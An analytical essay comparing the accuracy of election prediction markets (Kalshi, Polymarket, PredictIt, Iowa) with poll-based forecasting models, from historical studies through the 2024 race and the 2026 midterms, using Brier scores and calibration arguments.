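*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the share of markets in which the outcome that traders thought more likely happened. It covers more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. On election eve, the share was 93% on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

An exchange's hit rate depends heavily on how many of its contests are safe, so these figures are not a reliable ranking of the exchanges. Suppose one exchange lists 80 safe races with favourites at 98 cents and 20 close ones with favourites at 55 cents. If its prices are perfectly calibrated, its expected hit rate is 89%. An equally well-calibrated exchange with 20 safe races and 80 close ones at the same prices would have an expected hit rate of only 64%. A fairer test compares the hit rate with the average price of the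 favourites. A rate of 67% would be exactly right if favourites cost an average of 67 cents.

The exchanges also listed different kinds of questions. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket had more niche markets, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. These niche markets were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

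PredictIt's remaining lead doesn't prove that its prices were better. A Senate race in a safe state and one in a swing state are the same type of question, but traders find the first much easier to predict. PredictIt could have kept its lead just by listing more safe races.

Clinton and Huang also found that markets with more trading were no more accurate after accounting for the type of question. This is a reason not to treat volume as a sign of quality, but the finding has the same limitation, because the most heavily traded races are often the closest. Their favourites should lose more often even if trading makes prices more accurate.

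Comparing hit rates between years is just as difficult. In 2024, Kalshi had markets on only 9% of congressional races and Polymarket on 16%, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. By August 2026, at least one exchange had a market on 460 of the 470 seats. Many of the added seats were safe, which raises the hit rate. But the share of congressional markets on who would win a race fell from 92% to 55% as exchanges added markets on turnout, margins and endorsements, which may lower the hit rate.

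### Different prices for the same result

Clinton and Huang's evidence on efficiency is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on which races were close. They compared prices for Harris and Donald Trump on the Iowa Electronic Markets, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket. If one exchange prices a candidate at 55 cents and another at 60, at most one price can equal the true probability. Prices differed across the four exchanges, and their daily changes were only weakly related, so traders weren't reacting to the same news in the same way.

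A Harris contract and a Trump contract should together cost almost exactly $1. Good Authority reports that they did not on 62 of the 65 days before the election, and that opportunities for arbitrage were most common in the final two weeks. This doesn't show how much anyone could have earned. Taker fees on two 50-cent Kalshi contracts come to 3.5 cents, so buying both there for a total of 98 cents would not have made a profit.

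Price changes in the national presidential markets also tended to reverse in the short term. If a price is the best available estimate, no one should be able to predict its next change from the last one. If a contract that jumps from 60 to 64 cents usually falls back to 63 the next day, the initial jump was 1 cent too large. Clinton and Huang think such overreactions may come from the attention and speculation that presidential markets attract.

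Prices can appear to reverse without any change of opinion. If buyers bid 71 cents and sellers ask 74, the last traded price can alternate between the two as people buy and sell. This is a weaker explanation for reversals in a busy presidential market, where spreads are usually narrow.

*Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) found a short-lived jump after the debate between Joe Biden and Trump. This looks more like a real overreaction, although some of the reversal could reflect later news.

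These reversals seem to conflict with Le's results, because overreaction makes prices too extreme, while Le found them too close to 50 cents, partly in the same markets. The two findings can both be true if traders overreact by a cent or two from day to day but underestimate the favourite by much more over the whole campaign. A market can also be inefficient and still well calibrated. If a contract worth 70 cents alternates between 69 and 71, its price changes are predictable, but the calibration error is only one cent.

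### Millions of trades, few elections

Kalshi couldn't list contracts on control of Congress until October 2024, and Le's data ends in December 2025, so Le's Kalshi slopes cover one national election and no midterms. Le attributes Polymarket's slope of 1.98 in the table, which comes from 4.3 million trades, to a concentration of contracts on the 2024 election. Results for a category can also depend on a single contest, such as the New York City mayoral race, where Kalshi's contracts had slopes of up to 3.18.

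A million trades on one contract still have only one result, and contracts on the same election often have related results. In general, if *n* results each have a correlation of *r* with one another, they contain as much information about the average as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand contracts on one election are worth about 10 independent ones, and adding a million more hardly helps. To distinguish an 82.5% chance from a 70% chance by two standard errors takes about 54 independent results. At 10 per election, that is about six elections.

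How many 70-cent favourites win in an election depends partly on which parties they belong to. A swing towards Republicans helps Republican favourites and hurts Democratic ones, so if the favourites are evenly divided between the parties, much of the effect cancels out. If most belong to one party, they tend to win or lose together. In 2024 Trump won all seven battleground states. If his price had been 60 cents in each, the implied chance of winning all seven would have been under 3% with independent results, but 60% with results that always moved together. A calibration study that counted the seven wins as independent successes would greatly overstate the evidence that 60 cents was too low.

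Le partly allowed for such dependence. To estimate uncertainty, Le repeatedly drew random samples from the data and recalculated the gap between large and small trades. When Le kept all trades on a contract together in these samples, the confidence interval widened from 0.29–0.75 to 0.13–1.29. This still treats contracts on different states as independent. Sampling whole elections would be a better test, but the data include too few elections for that to work.

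The Iowa record is much smaller but may be more informative, because the exchange is decades older and its 44 markets can cover many more separate elections. Crane and Strumpf cite research by Eric Zitzewitz on betting returns from 1880 to 2025, which found no evidence that traders overpriced candidates on the left or the right. That is some evidence against partisan bias, but prices can be fair to both parties on average and still be too close to 50 cents.

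### Whether to correct a price

Le advises readers to treat a 70-cent political price a week before resolution as about an 83% chance. This helps only if the pattern lasts, which Le calls an open question. The 2022 Senate race is a small test. On the eve of the election, Polymarket gave Republicans about a 66% chance of winning the chamber. Applying Polymarket's slope of 1.98 for two days to a week before resolution would have raised that to 79%. Republicans lost, so the correction would have worsened the Brier score from 0.44 to 0.62. This single result favours the original price over the corrected one by only 1.6 to 1.

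The correction is riskier for strong favourites, because a slope of 1.83 turns 95% into 99.5%. When a candidate whom Kalshi had at 95% lost in Wisconsin in August 2026, one of its founders replied that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). The corrected forecast would have given that loss a 0.5% chance.

Correcting a price that was already right is as harmful as failing to correct one that was too close to 50 cents. If the full correction raises the forecast for a 70-cent contract from 70% to 82.5%, either mistake adds about 0.016 to the expected Brier score, the square of the 12.5-point gap. A partial correction is safer when it is unclear whether the bias will continue. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that 70-cent contracts will again pay out 82.5% of the time, and otherwise trusts the price, should put the probability at about 74%.

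## How markets compared with poll-based forecasts up to 2024

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether market prices or poll-based forecasts have usually been closer to election results. They have mostly studied presidential elections, which attract the most polls and trading. Much of the disagreement is about how to compare the two fairly.

### Iowa prices and raw polls

The early evidence for markets came from vote-share contracts on the Iowa Electronic Markets. These pay one cent for each percentage point of the vote that a candidate wins, so Barack Obama's contract paid 54 cents in 2008. The price is a forecast of the candidate's vote share, not the probability of winning, so researchers can compare it directly with a poll.

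*Prediction market accuracy in the long run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared market prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market price at the time of each poll was closer than the poll to the final two-party vote split 74% of the time. More than 100 days before the vote, the market was significantly more accurate than the polls in all five elections.

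But those 964 comparisons involve only five election results. If market prices are close to the final vote at the start of a campaign and the polls aren't, the market will beat one poll after another for the same reason.

### Polls projected to election day

Erikson and Wlezien (2008) repeated the comparison in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?* and got almost the same result. Over roughly the last 200 days of the five campaigns, the market price missed the final vote share by an average of 2.4 points, and the latest poll missed it by 4.5. But they thought it was wrong to compare markets with raw polls, because a poll in May measures what voters want in May, and big leads usually shrink by November. Traders allow for this, and forecasters can adjust the polls to do the same.

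To do so, they estimated an equation for each day of the campaign, using polls since 1952:

Final vote share − 50 = α + β × (poll share − 50)

Both shares are for the party holding the presidency. The projection for each election used only data from earlier elections. About 200 days before the vote, β was below 0.4. If β is 0.4 and α is zero, a party polling at 60% is projected to win 54% of the vote.

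The daily projections were more accurate than market prices in three of the five elections. When a week's polls were averaged, the projections were more accurate in four and tied in the fifth. The daily result is almost no evidence that the projections were better, because a method exactly as good as the market would win at least three times out of five half the time.

The projections did better against Iowa's contracts on who would win. Erikson and Wlezien converted each projected vote into a probability, using its standard error and a normal distribution, and these probabilities beat the market in all four elections from 1992 to 2004. Traders had expected too much to change before election day, a mistake that pushes prices too close to 50 cents. For example, if the projected vote is 54% and the standard error is 3 points, the leader has a 91% chance of winning, but a trader who thinks the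 standard error is 5 points would pay only 79 cents.

Some researchers still compare markets with raw polls. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) found that Polymarket beat polling in 2024, particularly in swing states. This result doesn't answer the objection from 2008, because a good forecaster would adjust the polls first.

### Before and after scientific polling

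Five elections are too few to show whether prices contain information that polls lack. *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) therefore uses prices from the end of 30 presidential campaigns between 1880 and 2008. The prices came at first from street betting in New York's financial district, and later also from London bookmakers and online exchanges.

| | 1880–1932, before scientific polls | 1936–2008, with polls |
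|---|---|---|
| Elections | 14 | 16 |
| Correlation between market odds (in logarithms) and the vote | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Typical error in predicting vote share from the price | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Elections with the wrong favourite | 1 | 3 |

Final polls since 1936 correlated at 0.91 with the vote, much more strongly than market prices did. When Erikson and Wlezien used polls and prices together to predict the vote, the prices did not improve the prediction. Traders seem to have largely followed the polls, including when the polls were wrong. In 1948 they priced Thomas Dewey at 89 cents, but he lost to Harry Truman.

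This doesn't prove that polls made traders worse at forecasting. The two periods also differ in where people bet and how much money they staked. A small contribution from traders would be hard to detect with only 16 elections and prices that closely follow the polls. The study also used only prices from the end of each campaign, when polls are most accurate. The market's clearest advantage in Berg, Nelson and Rietz's data came more than 100 days before the election.

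### Correcting the prices too

In 2008 Erikson and Wlezien adjusted the polls but not the market prices. The economist David Rothschild adjusted both in a study of that year's state-level races. Erikson and Wlezien cite his study as strong support for markets. FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts were slightly more accurate on average than Intrade's raw prices. But after Rothschild corrected the prices for the tendency to undervalue favourites, they were more accurate than the corrected polls. The corrected prices had the largest advantage early in the campaign and in races where the outcome was uncertain.

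If this is right, traders had useful information that the raw price only partly reflected. But a reader has to choose the correction before the election, and estimates of the right correction vary widely. Rothschild's result also comes from a single election year.

### Betting on the model's forecast

In *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2021) compared the Economist's 2020 forecasting model with PredictIt by simulating whether a trader who believed the model could have made money betting on 13 competitive states. The trader started with $1,000 for each state and had logarithmic utility. Every day from April 1 to November 2, the trader bought or sold contracts according to the gap between the forecast and the price.

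In Wisconsin, the trader began by betting against Joe Biden because the model gave him a lower chance of winning than PredictIt did. The model's forecast then rose above the market price, and by the day before the election the trader had almost 1,500 Biden contracts and less than $90 in cash. Biden won the state, and the trader finished with $1,574, a return of 57%. If Biden had lost, the trader would have lost more than 90% of its money.

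Across the 13 states, the trader turned $13,000 into $15,045, a return of 16%. But on the eve of the election, the trader's holdings were worth only $13,038. Almost all the profit therefore came from the election results rather than from PredictIt's prices moving towards the model's forecasts during the campaign.

This is weak evidence because the election results were so close. The return would have fallen to 4% if Biden had lost Wisconsin, and the trader would have lost 1.4% if Biden had also lost Arizona. Biden won the two states by a combined margin of only 31,141 votes. Sethi and colleagues warn against treating their study as a meaningful contest between models and markets, because it covers just 13 closely related results.

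Another test against PredictIt's 2020 prices was less favourable to models. Crane and Strumpf describe earlier work by Crane and Vinson in which a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight in 2020 could profit on PredictIt only from contracts nearly certain to pay. PredictIt's fees and stake limits kept those contracts below a dollar, so the profit came from the exchange's rules. In races that were in doubt, PredictIt did better than FiveThirtyEight. Whether models or PredictIt did better in 2020 therefore depended on which model and which races were compared.

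### Combining a model with a market

Over the seven months, the Economist's model had a Brier score of 0.1523 in the 13 states and PredictIt had 0.1539, which is practically a tie. PredictIt was more accurate in the spring, especially April, and the model was more accurate from September. This fits the earlier evidence that markets have their biggest advantage well before election day.

A simple average of the two forecasts scored 0.1499, better than either. On the day before the election, the model scored 0.134, the market 0.141 and the average 0.123.

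The average can't beat both forecasts in any one race, because it lies between them. It can do so over many races because the Brier score penalizes large errors heavily. If the model's probability is *a*, the market's is *b* and the outcome is *o* (1 or 0), then

((*a* + *b*)/2 − *o*)² = ½(*a* − *o*)² + ½(*b* − *o*)² − ¼(*a* − *b*)²

The averaged forecast's score is therefore the mean of the two scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. On election eve, the mean of the two scores was about 0.138 and the averaged forecast scored 0.015 less, which implies that the model and the market typically differed by about 24 percentage points.

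The model and PredictIt also erred in different states. The model gave Biden a 78% chance in Florida and 67% in North Carolina, but he lost both. PredictIt gave him only about 74% in Minnesota and 72% in New Hampshire, and he won both comfortably.

Averaging two forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If the forecasts have equal standard errors and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging reduces the standard error by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible when traders rely on the same polls as the model, the reduction is only 5%. Forecasters can also combine the sources in a single model. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a working paper by Mikhail Chernov, Vadim Elenev and Dongho Song does this by adding market prices and economic indicators to polling data.

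Sethi and colleagues also suggest putting their simulated trader into an experimental market with real people. The trader's influence over the price would grow if the model's forecasts made money and shrink if they didn't.

### The 2024 presidential race

Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 58% chance of winning in 2024, while Nate Silver's model finished at 50–50. Trump's victory was only 1.16 times as likely under Polymarket's forecast as under Silver's, so it is weak evidence that the market was more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* makes the same point, lowering its confidence that the market was wrong and forecasters at 50% were right from 90% to 88% after the result.

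*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) compared Polymarket's forecasts with those of the Economist, Silver Bulletin and FiveThirtyEight from early August until election day. It covered the presidential winner, the popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races.

They again used a simulated trader, partly because daily Brier scores can reward a flawed model. Suppose a model mistakenly raises a candidate's chance from 50% to 60% for two weeks, then returns to 50%. If the candidate wins, the mistake improves the model's daily score during those weeks from 0.25 to 0.16. But if the market stays at 52% throughout, a trader who follows the model buys at 52 cents, sells at the same price when the forecast falls back, and gains nothing.

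Trump's chance of winning in Silver Bulletin's forecast similarly rose for two weeks after the Democratic convention before falling back. Crane and Strumpf explain that the model reduced Kamala Harris's polling averages by 1 to 2 points to offset an expected short-lived boost in the polls, which never came.

No model beat Polymarket on the presidential winner, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. According to Undark, Polymarket wasn't much better than the models on the popular vote or the Electoral College, and it did particularly badly on congressional races. In mid-October, its traders gave Harris a 62% chance of winning the popular vote, according to Fortune (2024), but Trump won it.

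Crane and Strumpf, who used trading data supplied by Kalshi, are more favourable to markets. They calculated average daily Brier scores for the last month of the campaign. The table shows these scores and how much people spent on Kalshi's contracts.

| Contest | Spent on Kalshi | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
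| Presidency, 56 states and districts | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.261 | 0.233 | – |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | – |

Silver Bulletin scored 0.241 on the national race, so all three models did worse there than any of the markets. PredictIt, with its $850 cap, scored 0.219, worse than the uncapped markets.

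Crane and Strumpf also ran a profitability test in which a trader bought one Kalshi contract a day on whichever side was underpriced according to the model. A trader following any of the three models would have lost between 92% and 100% of the money staked on the national race. The test was close to a single bet repeated for a month, so these losses are not decisive. The models usually gave Trump a lower chance than Kalshi did, so the trader kept buying Harris contracts at around 43 cents. If Harris had won, those purchases would have more than doubled the trader's money.

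### Why the congressional races came out differently

The same trader would have made 58 cents per dollar by following FiveThirtyEight in the 24 House districts, and 32 cents on control of the House. In the Senate races, following FiveThirtyEight earned 5 cents per dollar and following the Economist lost 7, so neither the market nor the forecasts had much of an advantage.

Thin trading is the obvious explanation. Barnard College (2025), where Sethi teaches, says the races in which models did better had fewer participants. People traded about $3.6 billion on Polymarket's presidential contract, while the Anti-Corruption Data Collective puts betting on all the 2024 congressional races at $92.4 million. Few traders have a reason to study an obscure House district, while a model can cover every district with almost no extra work once someone has built it.

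But the 2024 figures can't show that more trading would have solved the problem. Kalshi's House contracts opened only six days before the election, so their traders also had little time to trade. House races also suit statistical models, which can forecast a race without polls of that district. The 24 House results weren't independent of one another, and Crane and Strumpf concede that their sample is too small to tell whether the problem was thin trading or just a bad week.

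The evidence on control of the House is even weaker. FiveThirtyEight's Brier score equals that of a forecaster who gave Republicans, who won, a chance of about 52% every day, while Kalshi's corresponds to about 49%. A 3-point difference on one contract is very little evidence of which method is better.

The studies also disagree about the Senate, where Crane and Strumpf found almost no difference between the markets and FiveThirtyEight. One possible reason is that Sethi and colleagues included August and September, when congressional markets had less trading, while Crane and Strumpf began in October. The studies also used different races and betting rules.

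Congressional races still matter most for judging midterm markets, because a midterm has no presidential contract. Pollsters survey the presidential race constantly, and thousands of traders know the candidates well. Control of Congress depends on dozens of contests with less polling and fewer traders who know the candidates. Presidential results are therefore a poor guide to midterm markets. The 2022 scores, in which FiveThirtyEight did better than the real-money markets, are more relevant.

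The thin-trading explanation fits some midterm contracts better than others. By late October 2026, Kalshi's contract on Senate control had attracted $114 million, closer to the amount for its 2024 presidential contracts than to the $10.1 million Kalshi had for 19 Senate races. If lack of money was the main problem in 2024, prices for control of a chamber should be more reliable than prices for individual districts. But if the problem was that traders are worse than models at combining information from many races, more money might not help much.

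### When traders can know more

Markets have their clearest advantage when something happens that a model's builder didn't plan for. Before Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, traders could bet on whether he would, while models had no good way to estimate the chance. Harris's price for winning passed Biden's days before he withdrew, according to Fortune (2024). Three days before his withdrawal, Polymarket had contracts on her choice of running mate.

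In a midterm, the equivalent might be a scandal, a candidate's withdrawal or a court ruling on district boundaries. Traders can react within minutes, while a model's forecast may not change until new polls appear, unless someone adjusts it by hand. The markets' advantage could last for weeks in a race with few polls, or disappear within days in one with many. But traders can also react quickly and be wrong, as the price jump after Pennsylvania's 2022 Senate debate showed.

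The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the Economist's 2024 model, expects markets to do better with "one-of-a-kind information" and models to do better with numerical data that arrives regularly, such as polls. He discusses this in a blog post on *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025). A few days before the 2024 election, a surprising poll in Iowa moved both market prices and forecasts. A model can weigh such a poll against other polls, other states and each firm's past results, which people find hard to do in their heads.

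It is less clear whether markets or poll-based forecasts have the advantage when polls are scarce. Traders can use local knowledge that no model includes, such as which campaign is attracting volunteers, but they may have very little of it. On the podcast Strength In Numbers, Sethi and the forecaster G. Elliott Morris discussed how markets can't give highly accurate forecasts when information is sparse.

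In New York's Democratic mayoral primary in June 2025, for example, Kalshi traders favoured Andrew Cuomo for months and turned to Zohran Mamdani, the eventual winner, only in the final stretch, when a prominent poll put him ahead, according to Axios' *Hot off accurate Mamdani, Trump calls, prediction markets show surprising muscle* (2025). Any good local information traders had before that poll hadn't been enough to make Mamdani the favourite.

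Gelman suggests that bettors could start from the market price and use changes in public forecasts to judge how much a new poll should move it. For example, if the market gives a party a 60% chance and a poll raises a good model's forecast from 50% to 53%, the bettor might move to about 63%. This keeps whatever traders know about unusual events and uses the model to interpret polls. It works only if the price hasn't already moved in response to the poll, because otherwise the bettor would count the poll twice.

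## How the markets did in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026, by more than most forecasters had expected. By December 4 they had 260 House seats, with two races undecided, and neither party had held such a large majority since the 1990 election, according to Lee (2026) in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. They gained nine Senate seats and lost none, giving them 56, including two independents who caucus with them.

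Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points, while the final generic-ballot averages showed them ahead by 8 to 9. Some of that gap may come from districts where only one party had a candidate, because the national total includes those votes, but the polls still clearly underestimated Democrats.

Traders on both big exchanges got the main result right by favouring Democrats in both chambers. It is harder to tell whether their prices were any better than a free public forecast.

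People bet more than $1.48 billion on the 2026 Election Day races, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Kalshi's election trading for the whole cycle passed $2.5 billion, up from $1.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, which included a presidential race.

### Prices and forecasts from March to November

The table compares market prices with some of the main forecasts. The July figures come from Decision Desk HQ (2026), a company that reports election results, and from Metaculus' *Which party will control the US Congress following the 2026 midterm elections?* The October 25 forecast comes from On Point Politics' *2026 midterm election forecast* (2026). The election-day figures come from *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026).

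| Date | Source | Democratic House | Democratic Senate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Kalshi | 84% | 51% | 50% |
| July 15 | Decision Desk HQ | 62% | 43% | – |
| July | Metaculus | 86% | 38% | 37% |
| August 3 | FiftyPlusOne | 85% | 55% | 53% |
| October 25 | On Point Politics | 93% | 78% | – |
| October 30 | Kalshi | – | 70% | – |
| October 30 | Polymarket | – | 73% | – |
| October 30 | Silver Bulletin | – | about 75% | – |
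| November 3 | Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% | – |
| November 3 | Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% | – |
| November 3 | FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% | 79% |
| November 3 | Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% | – |

Prices in the House markets were high all year. From late May to election day, they averaged 84% on Kalshi, the same as on that day in March, and 87% on Polymarket. Senate prices averaged 51% on Kalshi and 52% on Polymarket. Both Senate prices ended above 75%, so they were probably below 50% for part of the summer. Reuters reports that in April Kalshi traders put the chance of a "blue tsunami" at 55%, which is consistent with the price of a sweep having risen slightly since March.

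In February, with President Trump's approval falling, Tien and Lewis-Beck's model predicted that Republicans would lose 49 House seats. New district maps then improved their prospects. Race to the WH's *The 2026 House Forecast* put their chance of keeping the House at 18.9% on May 7 and 27.2% on May 13, after adding the maps for Florida, Tennessee and Virginia. A market price for House control that hardly moved could therefore reflect worsening national conditions for Republicans offset by the new maps.

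The Democrats' lead in FiftyPlusOne's generic-ballot average grew from 5 points at the end of July to 8.6 on election day. That 3.6-point gain was about twice what the president's party lost on average over the same period in past campaigns. The gain mattered most in the Senate, where the 7-point national margin forecast in August had barely made Democrats favourites.

In September, the Iowa Electronic Markets and Kalshi disagreed about the Senate, according to the special issue of *PS: Political Science & Politics* on the midterms. Gruca and Rietz found that neither exchange consistently led the other from day to day, so it would have been hard to know which one to believe.

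Later that month, Yglesias (2026) wrote in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that the markets gave Democrats perhaps slightly lower odds than Nate Silver's model did. Traders still gave Democrats a better chance of winning a Senate seat in Texas or Alaska than they gave Republicans in Michigan.

Between the Friday before the election and election day, the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate rose by about 7 percentage points in Silver's model, 5.5 on Kalshi and 3 on Polymarket. *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) reported that Democrats had gained in the polls over the previous two weeks in eight of the 12 closest Senate races. By then the House looked so safe for the Democrats that FiftyPlusOne gave them the same chance of winning both chambers as of winning the Senate.

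### Was 50% too low in the spring?

A sweep doesn't prove that 50 cents was the wrong price in March, because events with a 50% chance happen half the time. A forecaster who said 75% would have given the result only 1.5 times the probability that the market did.

The later rise doesn't prove that traders were slow, either, because a climb that large is common even when the starting price is right. If Kalshi's 51% for the Senate was exactly right in March, and the price then moved in small steps and always matched the true chance, it had a 68% chance of reaching 75.5% before the result. The price would either reach 75.5% or drop to zero first. Since a correct price doesn't rise or fall on average, the probability-weighted average of those two outcomes must equal the starting price, and 0.68 × 75.5 + 0.32 × 0 is about 51.

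The size of the win provides slightly more evidence. Suppose traders in March expected Democrats to win the national vote by 6.5 points, roughly the margin needed to win the Senate, with a standard error of 4.8 points. The actual margin of 14 points was 1.6 standard errors above that expectation. Someone who had expected 9 points would have given Democrats a 70% chance of winning the Senate, and would have rated a 14-point win about twice as likely as the traders did. But the margin doesn't show whether traders missed something in March or voters changed their minds later.

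The best argument that prices lagged is that some people read the conditions correctly at the time. Republicans lost 45 to 47 House seats, very close to Tien and Lewis-Beck's February forecast. Brookings also argued before the election that House forecasts underestimated Democrats, because many Trump supporters vote only when he is on the ballot and because college graduates, who now lean Democratic, vote more reliably in midterms.

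This argument relies partly on hindsight. With dozens of published forecasts, at least one was likely to end up close to the result, and Tien and Lewis-Beck later moved to a range of 17 to 33 seats, which was too low. Traders may have been slow to expect a Democratic Senate, but so were most forecasters. Most contributors to the *PS* special issue expected Republicans to hold the chamber, and in July both Decision Desk HQ and Metaculus had Democrats as underdogs there.

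FiftyPlusOne, which Morris helps to run, gave Democrats an average 57% chance of winning the Senate from late May, compared with 51% on Kalshi. The model wasn't public until August 3, however, so outsiders couldn't compare it with Kalshi's price for about the first ten weeks. Morris also says that FiftyPlusOne's forecast beat Kalshi's for both chambers on all 95 days from August 1. But when an event happens, the higher forecast always gets the better Brier score. A forecast that stayed above Kalshi's would therefore win every day if Democrats won and lose every day if they didn't, so the 95 days shouldn't be counted as 95 separate successes.

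A better test would use daily price changes. If traders were slow to react, a fall in the president's approval or a rise in the Democrats' polling lead should help predict price changes over the next week. The test would give hundreds of observations from one campaign, although many would overlap. The momentum that Gruca and Rietz sometimes found on Kalshi doesn't show whether traders were slow, because it has more than one possible cause.

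Researchers could also check whether spring prices usually underrate the party out of power. Raising that party's odds in spring would have made forecasts more accurate in 2026 but less accurate in 2022. In April 2022, PredictIt's traders gave the Republicans, who were then out of power, a 79% chance of winning the Senate, and they lost.

### The final odds on the Senate

The table shows scores for the last forecasts before the vote. Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* is a polling company's forecast, and Morris collected the other probabilities.

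| Forecaster | Democratic Senate | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 82% | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 79% | 0.043 | 0.24 |
| Polymarket | 76% | 0.056 | 0.27 |
| Kalshi | 75.5% | 0.060 | 0.28 |
| Focaldata | 67% | 0.109 | 0.40 |

The Economist gave each party about a 50% chance of winning the Senate. Decision Desk HQ and VoteHub also scored worse than the markets, with Brier scores of at least 0.13. The markets scored worse than the two best-known models but better than several others.

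The differences between the top scores are too small to mean much. Silver's model gave the result a probability only 1.09 times Kalshi's. The House forecasts are even less useful for comparison, because FiftyPlusOne's 98% and Kalshi's 94% were both close to certain. Morris calls FiftyPlusOne's House score of 0.0003 the best of any forecaster or market, but acknowledges that very small differences in modelling could have changed the order.

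Experts' ratings of individual races implied almost the same Senate odds as the markets. Morris and Marriner converted the labels of three rating organizations into probabilities by checking how often similar labels had proved right in the midterms from 2010 to 2022. In the Cook Political Report's House ratings, for example, the president's party won only about 40% of toss-ups and less than 2% of seats leaning to the other side. They simulated the election 20,000 times for each organization, with a national error shared by all the races. The chance of a Democratic Senate, averaged across the three organizations, was 76%. It was only about 62% with the labels taken at face value, counting toss-ups as 50% and leaning seats as 75%.

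A price near 75% was reasonable because Democrats' majority depended on a few states that they won by modest margins. On election day, Morris wrote that Democrats would win 54 Senate seats if the polls were as wrong as in 2018 and 2022, but only 50 if they missed as in recent presidential years (Political Wire, *The Final Forecasts*, 2026). Republicans would have kept control if Democrats had won only 50 seats.

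The results support this caution. Democrats' 51st seat was Kansas, which they won by 5.4 points. If every state had been 5.6 points more Republican, Democrats' national margin would have matched the 8.6 points in the final polls, and they would have narrowly lost Kansas and ended with 50 seats. States don't all move by the same amount, but the calculation suggests that Democrats could have lost the Senate even if the national polls had been accurate.

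For the second midterm in a row, a leading exchange's price was more favourable to Republicans than a leading model's forecast. Silver put the Democrats' chances at 82%, while Kalshi's price implied 75.5%. If the forecast's standard error was 4 points, that gap is equivalent to a 0.9-point shift towards the Republicans. The equivalent shift between FiveThirtyEight's forecast and PredictIt's price in 2022 was about 1.8 points. Polls in key states underestimated Democrats both times. A tendency for market prices to sit too close to 50% could explain the gap in 2026, but not in 2022, when the market price was further from 50% than the forecast. However, the pattern comes from only two elections, and traders in 2026 were more optimistic about Democrats than the Economist was.

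Correcting the 2026 Senate price for compression would have improved the forecast. Applying Le's Polymarket slope of 1.98, as with the 2022 Senate price, raises the probability of the actual result from 76% to 91%, a factor of 1.2. In 2022 the same correction lowered the probability of the actual result by a factor of 1.6. Across the two Senate elections together, the uncorrected prices did slightly better.

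### South Carolina, Texas and Ohio

The markets' first widely noticed miss of the night was in South Carolina's Senate race. Late on Tuesday afternoon, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Darline Graham, the Republican, a 70% chance of winning, according to Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026). Graham had been appointed to the seat after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, won by 4.5 points in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

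Like the market, most forecasters wrongly favored the Republican in South Carolina. Nine of 12 major ratings, including those based on Silver's and FiftyPlusOne's models, had the race leaning Republican, and the other three had it as a toss-up. On Point Politics did better, with Andrews ahead by 1.6 points on October 25. Assuming a standard error of 5 points, that lead gave her a 63% chance of winning, about twice the chance implied by the market price.

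Reuters says neither party considered the race competitive until the last few weeks, which left little time for good polls or for traders to study it. At 70%, prices on the exchanges were already well below those for a safe seat. Mississippi was a bigger surprise, because every major rating had the seat as likely or safe Republican, and the Democrat, Scott Colom, won by 0.8 points.

The Senate results in Ohio and Texas were in line with the odds. Polymarket gave the Democrat Sherrod Brown a 74% chance in Ohio, and he won by 5.3 points. James Talarico won Texas by 12 points. The summer polls that showed him narrowly ahead underestimated his margin, but they were much closer to it than FiftyPlusOne's calculation that excluded them.

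Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, also beat Texas governor Greg Abbott in what Reuters called "a stunning upset". Whether the result counts against the markets depends on the price of her contract. Her win would have been ordinary at 40 cents but a serious miss at 5 cents. It is also less surprising in hindsight because Talarico won too, and the same voters decided both races.

### Scoring the Senate races

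Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong track records, compared its "Superforecasters" with Polymarket on 16 Senate races, using probabilities from the day before the election. The Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026).

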